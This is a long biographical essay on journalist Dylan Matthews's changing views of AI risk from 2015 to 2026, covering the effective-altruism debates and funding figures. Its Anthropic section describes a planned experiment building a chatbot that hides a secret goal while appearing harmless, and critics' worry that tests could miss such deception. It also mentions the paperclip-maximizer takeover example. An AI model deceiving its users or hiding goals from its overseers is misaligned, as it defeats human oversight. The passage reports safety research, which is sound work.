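# Dylan Matthews's change of mind about AI risk, 2015–2026

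## The 2015 conference and the article Matthews wrote about it

Dylan Matthews is an American journalist. In August 2015 he argued in Vox, the news site where he worked, that fear of artificial intelligence was drawing effective altruism, a movement he admired, away from the world's poorest people. Eleven years later, Matthews (2026) took this back in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". By then he had left Vox for Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker he had profiled when it was called Open Philanthropy.

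### Effective altruism and its arithmetic

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with the money or time available. Their calculations tend to favour helping people in poor countries. Governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life, according to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, while saving one in the poorest countries costs far less. GiveWell, a nonprofit founded by two former hedge-fund analysts, looks for charities with evidence that they help people cheaply. Malaria bed nets did well in its research, but microloans did not. In 2014 it steered $28 million to the charities it recommended, according to HuffPost's preview of the conference Matthews attended, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*.

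Some members chose their jobs by the same calculation. In *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) argued that taking a well-paid job and donating a good part of the salary, which he called "earning to give", often does more good than working for a charity. Matt Wage, who was on the 2015 conference programme, had turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford to become a Wall Street trader. HuffPost reported that he gave away over $100,000 in his first year, about half his pre-tax income. One analyst estimated that saving a child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation cost about $3,340, so $100,000 would save about thirty children.

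When results are uncertain, effective altruists compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project certain to save ten lives has an expected value of ten lives. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, so a strict follower of the method picks it even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

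The numbers become very large when the danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, because the loss then includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the concept and also wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. A standard illustration is a factory AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into them. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* includes the example with the caution that nobody should expect this exact story. The general worry is that a capable system with a harmless-looking goal could go after physical resources that people need to live.

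### A friendly reporter

Matthews knew the movement mostly through its donors. His *Join Wall Street. Save the world* introduced Washington Post readers to earning to give in 2013, and the argument that followed was loud enough that GiveWell published its own position, *Our take on “earning to give”*, a month later. His Vox article *You have $8 billion* (Matthews 2015) profiled the Open Philanthropy Project, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were deciding how to give away their fortune. Open Philanthropy's *In the News* dates the profile to 24 April 2015. MacAskill's *Media Coverage* lists two more sympathetic pieces that Matthews published around the conference weekend: one on why eating eggs causes more suffering than eating beef (31 July) and one on choosing a career that does the most good (3 August).

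People inside the effective altruism movement considered Matthews friendly to it. In an otherwise severe reply, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), Ryan Carey wrote that Matthews was responsible for about half of Carey's favourite journalism on effective altruism. Robert Wiblin, who spoke at the conference, called him "effective altruism-sympathetic" in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015).

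He was not quite a stranger to the subject of AI either. The Open Philanthropy profile had brought him across people who worried about catastrophic risks, AI among them. But he still thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people", as Matthews put it later. (Cage-free commitments are promises by food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.)

### The weekend at Google

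EA Global is the effective altruism movement's main conference series. In 2015 it ran in Mountain View, Melbourne and Oxford, according to the Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University*. Matthews went to the Mountain View event, held on Google's campus from 31 July to 2 August. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, told HuffPost beforehand that he thought Google had more effective altruists than any other company.

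Matthews called a panel on AI risk the "most hyped event" of the conference, as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). The panel included Bostrom; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had drafted an open letter urging researchers to make AI beneficial; and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe AI. The celebrity on the panel was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had given $10 million to start such research that January. A photograph in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) also shows a fifth participant, Daniel Dewey.

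The rest of the programme was much more varied. Sebastian Farquhar and Michelle Hutchinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism pointed out in *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015) that, just before the panel, the audience heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy. There were also sessions on farm animals and on giving poor households cash with no conditions. Jeff Kaufman, one of the donors in Matthews's 2013 article, gave a talk on why effective altruists should put global poverty first. He wrote in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015) that he had expected to sit on a panel, learned about two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk, and skipped lunch to write it.

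Even so, most of Matthews's conversations with attendees were about AI risk, and he recalled being "really taken aback" by how much the subject dominated. This is one person's memory after eleven years, but it fits what others published at the time. The title of Melody Guan's account of the same weekend, which HuffPost ran on 3 August, begins with Musk and superintelligence, though Musk's fame alone may explain that.

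The people Matthews remembered meeting included Chris Olah, who was "doing AI stuff at Google"; Amanda Askell, who was working on a doctorate in philosophy; and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal. He did not recognize their names at the time. All three went on to prominent careers in AI, and Matthews later referred to them when he explained his change of mind.

### What AI was in the summer of 2015

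The technology that worried these people did not yet exist. Nobody had invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind later chatbots, and OpenAI would not be founded for some months. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was in the news for programs that learned to play Atari games. When a reader challenged Carey to show that machines might overtake people, he answered that they already had in backgammon, chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, driving and image recognition. He overstated how well machines could drive, and none of the systems he listed came close to a general-purpose mind.

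Few people worked on the danger. In August 2015, MIRI described itself as the only organisation specialising in long-term technical research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values. Carey listed the wider field's achievements as some theoretical results, a popular book, millions in donations from "eccentric billionaires" and meetings with officials in Britain and Germany. He granted that none of this yet showed how to build a safe machine.

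Ariel Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015. She thought this changed within the year, as *Superintelligence* found readers, researchers met at a safety conference in Puerto Rico and two open letters on AI came out. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the conference, so she had some stake in saying that opinion had shifted. But henryaj, a blogger who had joined effective altruism in about 2013, recalled in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that even a year after *Superintelligence* came out, the idea of a machine taking over "felt fanciful".

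### The article

Vox had published the article by 11 August, nine days after the conference closed. Carey's reply and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary are both dated that day. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprints the article's opening paragraphs. The headline continued, "I came away … worried."

Matthews began by praising effective altruism as "a powerful idea" that had already saved lives. He credited GiveWell with pushing donors towards evidence and away from sentiment, and the movement with taking the suffering of animals on factory farms seriously without the posturing he disliked in other campaigners. Later in the article, he described the Humane League, which used effective-altruist principles to campaign for better treatment of farm animals, as a sign of hope.

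Matthews's first worry was about who belonged to the movement. He described it as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and he thought its ideas had come to reflect those members' class interests more than a wish to help actual people. The organisers had said much the same about the tech workers. Alterman had told HuffPost that the stereotypical members were programmers, finance people and "tech types", because they already thought in terms of optimising things.

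He also disliked how much of its energy the movement spent on itself. Effective altruists use the term "meta-charity" for work that raises money or finds recruits for other good causes. They reason that if you persuade two people as able as you to do useful work, they will do twice what you could have done alone. Alterman had used a version of this argument to explain why the conference had booked the author of a book on personal charisma, since a more charming effective altruist would recruit more people. Matthews replied that "you have to stop being meta" at some point. Otherwise, he wrote, the movement would become very good at expanding but not necessarily any good at helping. Matt Ball (2021) quoted this passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours*. Matthews also found the participants self-congratulatory, and Farquhar and Hutchinson later conceded that there was "some truth to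 this".

Readers remembered that multiple attendees told Matthews global poverty was a "rounding error" next to preventing an AI catastrophe. He explained the arithmetic behind the phrase in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) quoted. By 2015, about 108 billion people had lived. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be nearer 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 percent of it. If all those people count equally, the poor of one century are a very small part of the total.

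Matthews had several objections to putting AI first. He argued, while conceding that he might be overgeneralising, that computer science majors had convinced each other that research in their own field was "the best way to save the world", which looked self-serving. When he raised doubts, attendees commonly answered that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighed anything poverty relief could do. He replied that by that logic you should also give $10 to a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless you pay for his spell, a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. He doubted that anyone could estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to tell a brilliant donation from a useless one. He questioned whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, whether such systems would be agents with their own aims or only tools, and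 what a "friendly" machine would be. He suspected that the work could backfire, since the obvious way to study the problem was to do more AI research. He also noted that the case for putting AI first assumed that people not yet born count as much as people alive now.

Matthews was reporting the argument from tiny probabilities as conference-goers had made it to him. MIRI in particular rejected that argument, but another attendee, commenting under Carey's reply, had also heard it that weekend.

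### How far it travelled

The article spread quickly. On 11 August, Carey wrote of "thousands of social media shares", and the next day NextBillion, Boing Boing and Philanthropy Daily ran excerpts. It helped that effective altruism was already in the news. MacAskill had just published *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to the movement, and he lists dozens of reviews, interviews and articles from that summer, in outlets including The Atlantic, the Financial Times and the New York Times.

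Other outlets repeated only parts of the article. The Chronicle of Philanthropy repeated the points about demographics and recruitment. Boing Boing repeated the calculations about future lives, introducing them with a line about "the coming AI uprising" and ending with a joke from the *Terminator* films. Philanthropy Daily (2015) also picked out the extinction calculations. A commenter on Carey's reply complained that people were treating the article as if it were only about AI, when Matthews had mainly written about the health of the movement. The line about computer science majors circulated longest. By December, Wiblin had seen versions of it several times and thought it inaccurate enough to need its own rebuttal.

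Farquhar and Hutchinson told their fellow effective altruists that the article was well worth reading, but Matthews later said that most of those he knew thought it was very bad. The Mountain View conference had been on the record for journalists, and Matthews wrote in 2026 that the rule "got changed for all subsequent events due to my actions". He disliked conflict and the reaction to the article made him sad, but he still believed that he had a point and that AI might be a serious wrong turn for the movement.

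## The 2015 arguments against AI-risk work and the replies

Carey and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote the two sharpest replies to Matthews. Alexander responded mostly to one passage, in which Matthews tried to estimate what a $1,000 donation to MIRI might achieve. Carey answered that passage and the other main objections to AI-risk work.

### Tiny probabilities

Matthews took his starting figure from Bostrom, who had estimated that the future could hold about 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and run human brains on computers. Even giving this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct, Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015) quotes the passage at length.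 Bostrom's figures multiply to 10³⁰ lives (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰), far more than he concluded. Matthews shrank the result further by writing that the cut in risk would save "100 billion more lives" than preventing the murder of a billion people, rather than a hundred billion times as many.

Matthews objected that nobody can know how much a donation reduces the risk. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the donation would then save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, which would make it brilliant. But if it lowers the chance by only 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves 10⁻¹³ of a life. Matthews thought that these probabilities were "literally just made up" and that nobody understood the risk well enough to choose between them, as the case for donating requires.

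His example of a wizard who charges $10 for a spell shows what goes wrong if you pay anyway. In the passage that Ball reprinted, you think there is a 10⁻¹⁷ percent chance that the wizard is telling the truth, and you should still pay, because the spell saves 10³² lives in expectation. (The figure should be 10³³, because 10⁻¹⁷ percent is a probability of 10⁻¹⁹.) Anyone can invent such a threat and make the stakes large enough to outweigh your doubts. Matthews credited Bostrom with the puzzle, but Carey pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had thought of it first and had offered it as an unsolved problem, not as a reason to pay.

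Alexander agreed that Pascal's mugging is shaky philosophy and wrote that the people worried about AI seldom relied on it. But he thought it was easy to choose between Matthews's two numbers, because "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number". (He had counted one zero too many. The smaller number has to be 10⁻⁶⁵ to give Matthews's own answer of 10⁻¹³ lives.)

To show how small such a number is, Alexander imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous machine. In that second, a tornado picks him up (10⁻¹²), a meteorite hits him (10⁻¹⁶) and terrorists blow up the building he lands on (10⁻¹⁵). A newspaper then lands on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have fought the 2016 election (10⁻⁴) to a perfect tie (10⁻²) and that the lottery ticket in his pocket has won for the second time running (10⁻¹⁶). Multiplied together, these probabilities come to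 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who takes Matthews's smaller number seriously therefore thinks that a donation to MIRI is about as likely to avert disaster as this whole sequence of events is to happen.

Alexander accepted made-up numbers because rough estimates are useful when the conclusion survives large errors in them. His example came from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers. It estimated that an average doctor's treatments add 4 years of healthy life to patients each year, while a tenth of the doctor's $150,000 salary, given to the right charity, could add 300. The first number is a guess, but even if it were fifty times too low, the donation would still do more good. Alexander also pointed out that giant asteroids threaten future generations too, and that astronomers know their yearly probability fairly well. Someone who rejects the argument about AI by assuming a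 much smaller probability therefore still has to answer the same argument about asteroids.

This argument shows that 10⁻⁶⁵ is not a credible estimate of the probability that a donation will matter, but it does less to settle what the donation is worth. Matthews's number was a change in the probability of extinction, which could be zero or negative even if the donation is far more likely than 10⁻⁶⁵ to matter. For example, if a gift to MIRI is as likely to do harm as good, its expected value is zero.

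Carey disputed Matthews's four reasons for doubting the danger. He answered that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, that intelligence is what gave humans power over animals, and that even a mere tool, if powerful enough, would let one person dominate everyone else. MIRI's researchers were already interested in what would make a machine "friendly". Carey argued that even someone who remains undecided should put the probability nearer 50 percent than 10⁻⁶⁵, and that doing otherwise mistakes "deep uncertainty" for deep scepticism. This seems right about the danger, since if each of the four doubts has even odds of being wrong, and they are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is one in sixteen.

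Carey also borrowed a comparison from Wiblin. A volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, and nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging. Carey thought it would take a lot of argument to show that AI-risk work was much less likely to succeed than that.

Neither he nor Alexander showed that AI-risk work does more good per dollar than poverty relief. The comparison depends on how much the work reduces the risk of extinction. If a year of MIRI's work lowered that risk by one in ten million, it would save 800 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people whom Carey counted as alive and nobody born later. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, according to GiveWell's overview of the field, so each life would cost about $1,550, less than half the $3,340 that one analyst had estimated for saving a child with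 bed nets. If the reduction were one in a billion, each life would cost about $155,000, and bed nets would be far cheaper. Nobody in 2015 could tell one in ten million from one in a billion, so Matthews's complaint about precision holds even for probabilities that are not absurdly small.

Matthews had written that the argument for AI-risk work required counting people not yet born equally with the living. Carey replied that Yudkowsky needed to assume much less: if each of the next dozen generations counts even a tenth as much as we do, together they outweigh us. That is true (12 × 0.1 is 1.2), but it only lowers the cost per life in the pessimistic case from $155,000 to about $70,000. If future people count fully, about 45 more generations as large as today's population would bring the cost down to that of bed nets. Those generations might span little more than a thousand years, so the argument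 never required Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, only a firm view about the moral weight of future people and some idea of how much risk a dollar removes.

GiveWell, which had the strongest reasons to care about the comparison, took a position between the two sides. In an overview published the same month as Matthews's article, it found the risks plausible and judged that extreme uncertainty, with so much at stake, "favors preparing for potential risks". Its staff had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing and found them largely unconvincing. But they also thought it was hard to know in advance whether the research would help, and they raised an objection that Matthews had not: if the danger was decades away, later researchers who understood it better might make the early work redundant.

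### Whether the work would backfire

Matthews suspected the work could backfire because he assumed that tackling the problem meant doing more AI research. Carey disagreed, because people worried about AI were also briefing politicians, organising researchers and trying to forecast the technology. Those who did do research had for years aimed for what Carey called differential progress, meaning faster progress on safety relative to raw intelligence. As an example, he cited a recent talk in which Stuart Russell argued for more work on methods by which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be very odd if every one of these activities made a catastrophe more likely.

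This reply answers Matthews's point as he stated it, because it names several things to do besides building better AI. It leaves open whether people would do those things in the right proportion. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), spending on AI safety doubled in 2016, while budgets for strategy, one of the activities Carey had cited, grew by only about 20 percent. Several key researchers moved that year from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which were trying to build advanced AI.

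MIRI's own research probably did little to speed up the development of later chatbots, because in 2014 it put little emphasis on deep learning. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the research did to make them safe. The worry about speeding up AI seems stronger when applied to the people concerned with safety than to the research itself. Dario Amodei, one of GiveWell's two main advisers on AI risk in August 2015, went on to run the AI company Anthropic, and critics later accused safety-minded people like him of speeding up the AI race.

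### Computer scientists and computer science

Matthews's remark about computer science majors was partly a joke, but he was also making an argument. People tend to overrate the importance of what they are good at, and a movement full of programmers had concluded that the world needed computer science research. He was suggesting that outsiders should therefore discount that conclusion.

In December 2015, Wiblin replied that the early believers he remembered were mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields. He had been studying genetics and economics himself. He said computer scientists had, if anything, resisted the idea longer than people in neighbouring subjects. He thought it more important that the belief did not flatter anyone. Most early believers saw no clear solution and thought themselves unqualified to look for one, so they became anxious and despondent.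 Almost everyone he knew who worried about AI by then had previously expected to be useful on poverty or animal suffering, so they did not need a new cause to feel important.

These are one insider's recollections, and Wiblin was himself worried about AI, but Carey's examples fit them. Bostrom began as a philosopher. Yudkowsky gave up his plan to build AI, the more glamorous project, to work on making it safe. Russell, a leading AI professor, came to share the concern during a sabbatical. A commenter under Wiblin's post recalled another point, made by Kaufman when the article came out. Kaufman had argued that the money in computer science is in companies, so a self-serving programmer would decide that the best way to save the world was to earn a large salary and donate some of it.

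A 2015 GiveWell survey also provides some evidence that people's jobs alone do not explain an interest in AI. About 60 percent of the larger donors who answered worked in technology or finance. They were much the same sort of people Matthews had found at the conference, but they were paying for malaria prevention.

Wiblin also argued that it was illogical to discount worries about AI because computer scientists held them. Nobody would be more convinced, he said, if chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors were worried and computer scientists were unconcerned. If critics dismiss experts as self-interested and everyone else as ignorant, no testimony could ever change their minds. Wiblin expected that physicists were also the first to worry about nuclear weapons. He was right that a motive does not make a claim false, but a reporter deciding how far to trust a room full of confident people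 can still reasonably ask what they have in common. Wiblin conceded that other biases might be at work, such as the tendency of people in every age to think they live at a uniquely crucial moment.

### Whether AI took money from the poor

Matthews's most important complaint was that AI-risk work was crowding out work on global poverty. In the opening that NextBillion reprinted, he wrote that effective altruism had begun with global poverty and was "becoming more and more about funding computer science research". If the movement's money and attention are limited, that shift leaves less of both for the poor.

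Farquhar and Hutchinson replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism that the people focused on AI were a minority and that several of the movement's main organisations still worked on the developing world. They also rejected the phrase "rounding error", writing that it was "not defensible" to dismiss the suffering of poor people. They argued that even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should value poverty relief, because healthier and better-educated people make later generations richer and more peaceful. A commenter suggested that they could have defended AI-safety work more strongly. The commenter argued that many people who would not give their own next dollar to AI safety would still want somebody to work on it, since it would be strange for a multi-billion-dollar industry to have no one asking what happens if it succeeds.

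Jeff Kaufman, who had argued for global poverty at the conference, made the more direct reply in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015). He thought the AI-risk advocates were wrong, though not obviously so. They disagreed on questions such as whether it matters morally to bring more people into existence and whether anyone can make progress without good feedback. But he argued that most donors to AI-risk work would have spent the money on themselves if they had never heard of effective altruism. A few had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but far more people had joined the movement and begun giving much larger sums to poverty charities.

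Kaufman offered no figures for this, and his argument addresses money better than status. A commenter who leaned towards global poverty wrote under Carey's reply that the cause "genuinely is increasingly marginalised and dismissed" within the movement. The commenter claimed that organisations often emphasised poverty to attract recruits, whom they could then steer towards existential risk or movement-building. The commenter had not attended the conference and declined to name the organisations, but cited another member's observation that people committed to fighting poverty "often seem to be looked on as incomplete or fledgling EAs". Farquhar and Hutchinson's assurances do not answer this complaint, since people can look down on a cause that still gets most of the money.

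In 2015, poverty did receive most of the money. GiveWell tracked $110.1 million in donations to its recommended charities that year. AI Impacts estimated spending on AI safety at $3.28 million, up from $1.75 million in 2014. The estimate excludes Musk's $10 million because it assumes researchers spent none of it until 2016, but adding the whole gift would still leave GiveWell's charities with about eight times as much. AI safety work could not yet have diverted much money from the poor, so Matthews was objecting to a trend.

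Matthews was right about the direction of funding. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts AI safety funding at about $111 million in 2024, roughly 34 times the comparable 2015 figure before adjusting for inflation, though the 2024 figure includes $10 million from a government programme. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimated that organisations linked to effective giving moved about $2 billion in 2025. About half went to global health and about 30 percent to reducing global catastrophic risks, including pandemics as well as AI, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these organisations, directed about half of its money to catastrophic risks and about 35 percent to global health. Its grants for technical AI-safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter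 from the CEO* (2026).

But half of $2 billion is $1 billion, about nine times what GiveWell's charities had received in 2015, so funding for global health grew even as its share of the total fell. Displacement would mean that it would have grown faster still without AI, which spending figures alone can't establish. Even the trends are hard to read. The original version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) described a squeeze on global health, to the benefit of AI and other long-term causes, as "really taking effect" in 2025. Its author withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied missing data. One reader calculated from the same figures that between 2022 and 2024 grants for long-term and existential risks had fallen by 13 percent and grants for global health by 9 percent.

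The nearest thing to a documented case came in October 2023, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, after committing $350 million in 2022. The main cause was a fall of about a third in its available assets since the end of 2021. But it also said it planned to spend less on global health than it had expected partly because its opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks had grown. Some of the money GiveWell lost went to other programmes for people alive now, such as cleaner air in South Asia. Open Philanthropy also expected other donors to cover GiveWell's best opportunities, based on a projection that they would give $421 million in 2024, but they gave $307 million.

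Kaufman's answer fits Open Philanthropy poorly. He was thinking of a programmer who would otherwise have bought a nicer car, but most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who planned to give away nearly everything they had within their lifetimes. Any dollar they spend on AI therefore can't go to bed nets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, acknowledged in the letter that the organization still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds.

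Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced a partial reversal of the cut. By then the couple's foundation was about 50 percent richer than at the end of 2023. By July 2026 the commitment had reached $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and GiveWell expected its grants for the year to approach or exceed that sum. Money made from AI may also end up paying for bed nets. Moore wrote that many of the people now becoming wealthy, including Amodei, had belonged to the movement before they were rich, and that some had given through GiveWell for years. He cautioned that nobody knows whether the money will arrive or which causes will get it.

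## His writing on AI at Vox, 2018–2025

Between 2018 and 2025, Matthews gradually went from leaving much of the subject of AI to colleagues to reporting on it as a serious danger, though he kept several of his 2015 doubts. He set out his views most fully in 2023, in a long company profile and two interviews, but he did not take back the 2015 article in any of them.

### Future Perfect and its funders

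Vox launched Future Perfect, a section about how to do the most good, on 15 October 2018, with Matthews as lead writer. A year later, Matthews wrote that he and his editor, Ezra Klein, had long discussed what they would cover if told only to write about the most important things in the world, particularly those that got little coverage. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months to start the section, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Asked why the section was needed, Matthews gave animal welfare as his example. The opening-day pieces that Nieman Lab described were about Bill Gates, extreme poverty and epidemics.

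Later funding came from people closer to effective altruism and, in one case, to the AI industry. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists the hedge-fund investor James McClave, Animal Charity Evaluators and the BEMC Foundation as major donors between 2020 and 2023. BEMC was McClave's foundation, and he had also invested early in Anthropic, which Matthews later profiled. Vox disclosed the connection and said the foundation had no say in what the section published. In 2022 the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project planned for 2023. The project's funding stopped when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

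Future Perfect took AI risk seriously from the start. A reader noted in *Planning For A Distant Future* (2018) that, within two weeks of the section's launch, its newsletter included the philosopher Nick Beckstead's suggestions for shaping the far future, among them technical research towards a "Friendly AI". But the AI articles that people there singled out were by writers other than Matthews. In *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring* (2021), Kelsey Piper counted the case for catastrophic AI risk among the stories she was proudest of. In his one-year retrospective, Matthews praised Piper and Sigal Samuel for putting ethics first in their AI coverage. He listed animal welfare and the politics of China and India as topics he wished he had covered more himself.

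### Longtermism

Matthews's clearest statement in these years on the philosophy behind AI-risk work was *The case for caring about the year 3000* (Matthews, 2019), published in December 2019. It discusses longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and responds to a paper by the Oxford philosophers MacAskill and Hilary Greaves. They defended a strong version of longtermism, arguing that when we judge an action we can often ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties.

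The argument rests on much the same arithmetic Matthews had heard at the 2015 conference, in which future people vastly outnumber those alive now. He found it so tidy that he suspected it was missing something. The obvious objection was that nobody knows how to influence the far future reliably. He illustrated this with the philosopher James Lenman's example of a fifth-century bandit who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant turns out to be Hitler. Greaves and MacAskill answered that some actions have a predictable long-term benefit, such as reducing the risk of extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic.

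Matthews still called himself mostly "short-termist". He gave to global poverty charities because he was much more confident that people know how to prevent malaria deaths than how to keep humanity going for another thousand years. But he also thought Greaves and MacAskill had made a strong argument that he should put more time and money into humanity's long-term survival. In 2015 he had used much the same uncertainty to argue that donors couldn't tell a brilliant gift from a useless one. Now he gave it as a reason for his own choice of charity, and one he might have to reconsider. The newsletter is evidence that his view of longtermism had softened, but it doesn't mention AI, so it is only indirect evidence that his view of AI risk had softened too.

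In August 2022 Matthews published *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*. He wrote that the movement had changed his life, "overwhelmingly for the better", by getting him out of the narrow world of Washington politics. At its gatherings he might meet one person studying whether insects are conscious and another developing foods that people could eat after a nuclear, climate or AI disaster. A weekend like that had worried him in 2015, but by 2022 he wanted the movement to keep its strangeness above all else.

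Matthews still worried that effective altruism was becoming more longtermist and more political, and that its future depended too heavily on a few very rich donors. One of the richest, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune three months later when FTX collapsed.

### Inside Anthropic

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The following May, Matthews visited Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 as a company that would put safety first. Among the staff he recognised Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, whom he had met at the 2015 conference. Vox published his profile of the company, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, on 17 July 2023.

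The profile opens with a planned experiment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to build a version of the company's chatbot, Claude, that deceived its users. It would have a public goal, giving helpful and harmless answers, and a secret one, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger would then apply the standard method for improving a chatbot's behaviour. People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training rewards the chatbot for answers the second model scores highly. If the deception survived, developers would know they needed something better. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume it would survive, since training might remove simple deception just because it is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that if the model stopped deceiving people, that might only mean he hadn't tried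 hard enough to make it deceptive.

Anthropic justified building powerful models by pointing to experiments like this one. Kaplan, a former physics professor, thought theorists go wrong without something real to test their ideas on, and only well-funded companies could afford to build the most advanced systems. Critics told Matthews this approach was dangerous. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said tests might fail to expose a deceptive system, and wanted the leading companies to agree to stop. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a former Future Perfect fellow, worried that a company that wanted to be seen as a top AI lab would have a reason to release ever more advanced models.

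Matthews had suspected in 2015 that AI-safety work could backfire. Anthropic was a much better example of this than any available then, and he pressed its leaders about it. They told him they could hardly cause a race while they were behind OpenAI. He replied in the article that Pepsi is behind Coca-Cola, yet Coca-Cola would behave differently if Pepsi did not exist. Jack Clark, another founder, said that politicians respond to dangers they can see in an existing system. Matthews asked him whether that meant building a "super bomb" so that people would regulate it. Clark answered that he wanted people to see that this technology would produce the bomb, and to regulate the technology before it did.

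Matthews himself wrote of "the very real risks posed by powerful AI". He also noted that Anthropic's claim that safety research required billions of dollars could seem more than a little self-serving, a milder form of his old suspicion about computer science majors. He thought the founders' decision to start a private company made sense because Congress would have been slow to set up a public laboratory, but he was uneasy about subjecting such important work to pressure from investors. He left open whether Anthropic was making AI safer or only bringing the danger closer.

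### What he said in interviews

A week later, Matthews talked about his reporting on AI and nuclear weapons in Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023). He thought the comparison worked best for the potential for harm and the speed of events, since less than seven years passed between the first experiments that split the nucleus and the destruction of two cities. He found it weaker for regulation, because nuclear fission changed how people got energy and not much else, while AI looked more like electricity or the internet, and people would be less willing to restrict it as it became more useful.

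He also borrowed a remedy from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to share information about the bomb with Stalin to prevent an arms race. Matthews suggested that countries tell each other who was buying advanced chips and who was training which models, and that the chips allow countries to check that nobody was developing something dangerous. He did not want companies to publish everything.

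Some people thought AI executives talked about extinction to make their products sound impressive. Matthews found this "a little far-fetched", because several of them had been writing about the danger for years before they had anything to sell. But he was "totally open" to their being mistaken, since there was plenty of theory about very advanced AI and little evidence. His argument is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it does less to answer his own complaint from 2015 that people can sincerely believe something because it flatters them.

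Matthews discussed his doubts further in *Journalism in the age of AI*, an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast that Spencer Greenberg recorded in front of an effective altruist audience and released on 5 October 2023. Matthews had little confidence in his ability to predict what superintelligent machines would do. He said he usually checked whether the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had written about a question and, if she had, deferred to her.

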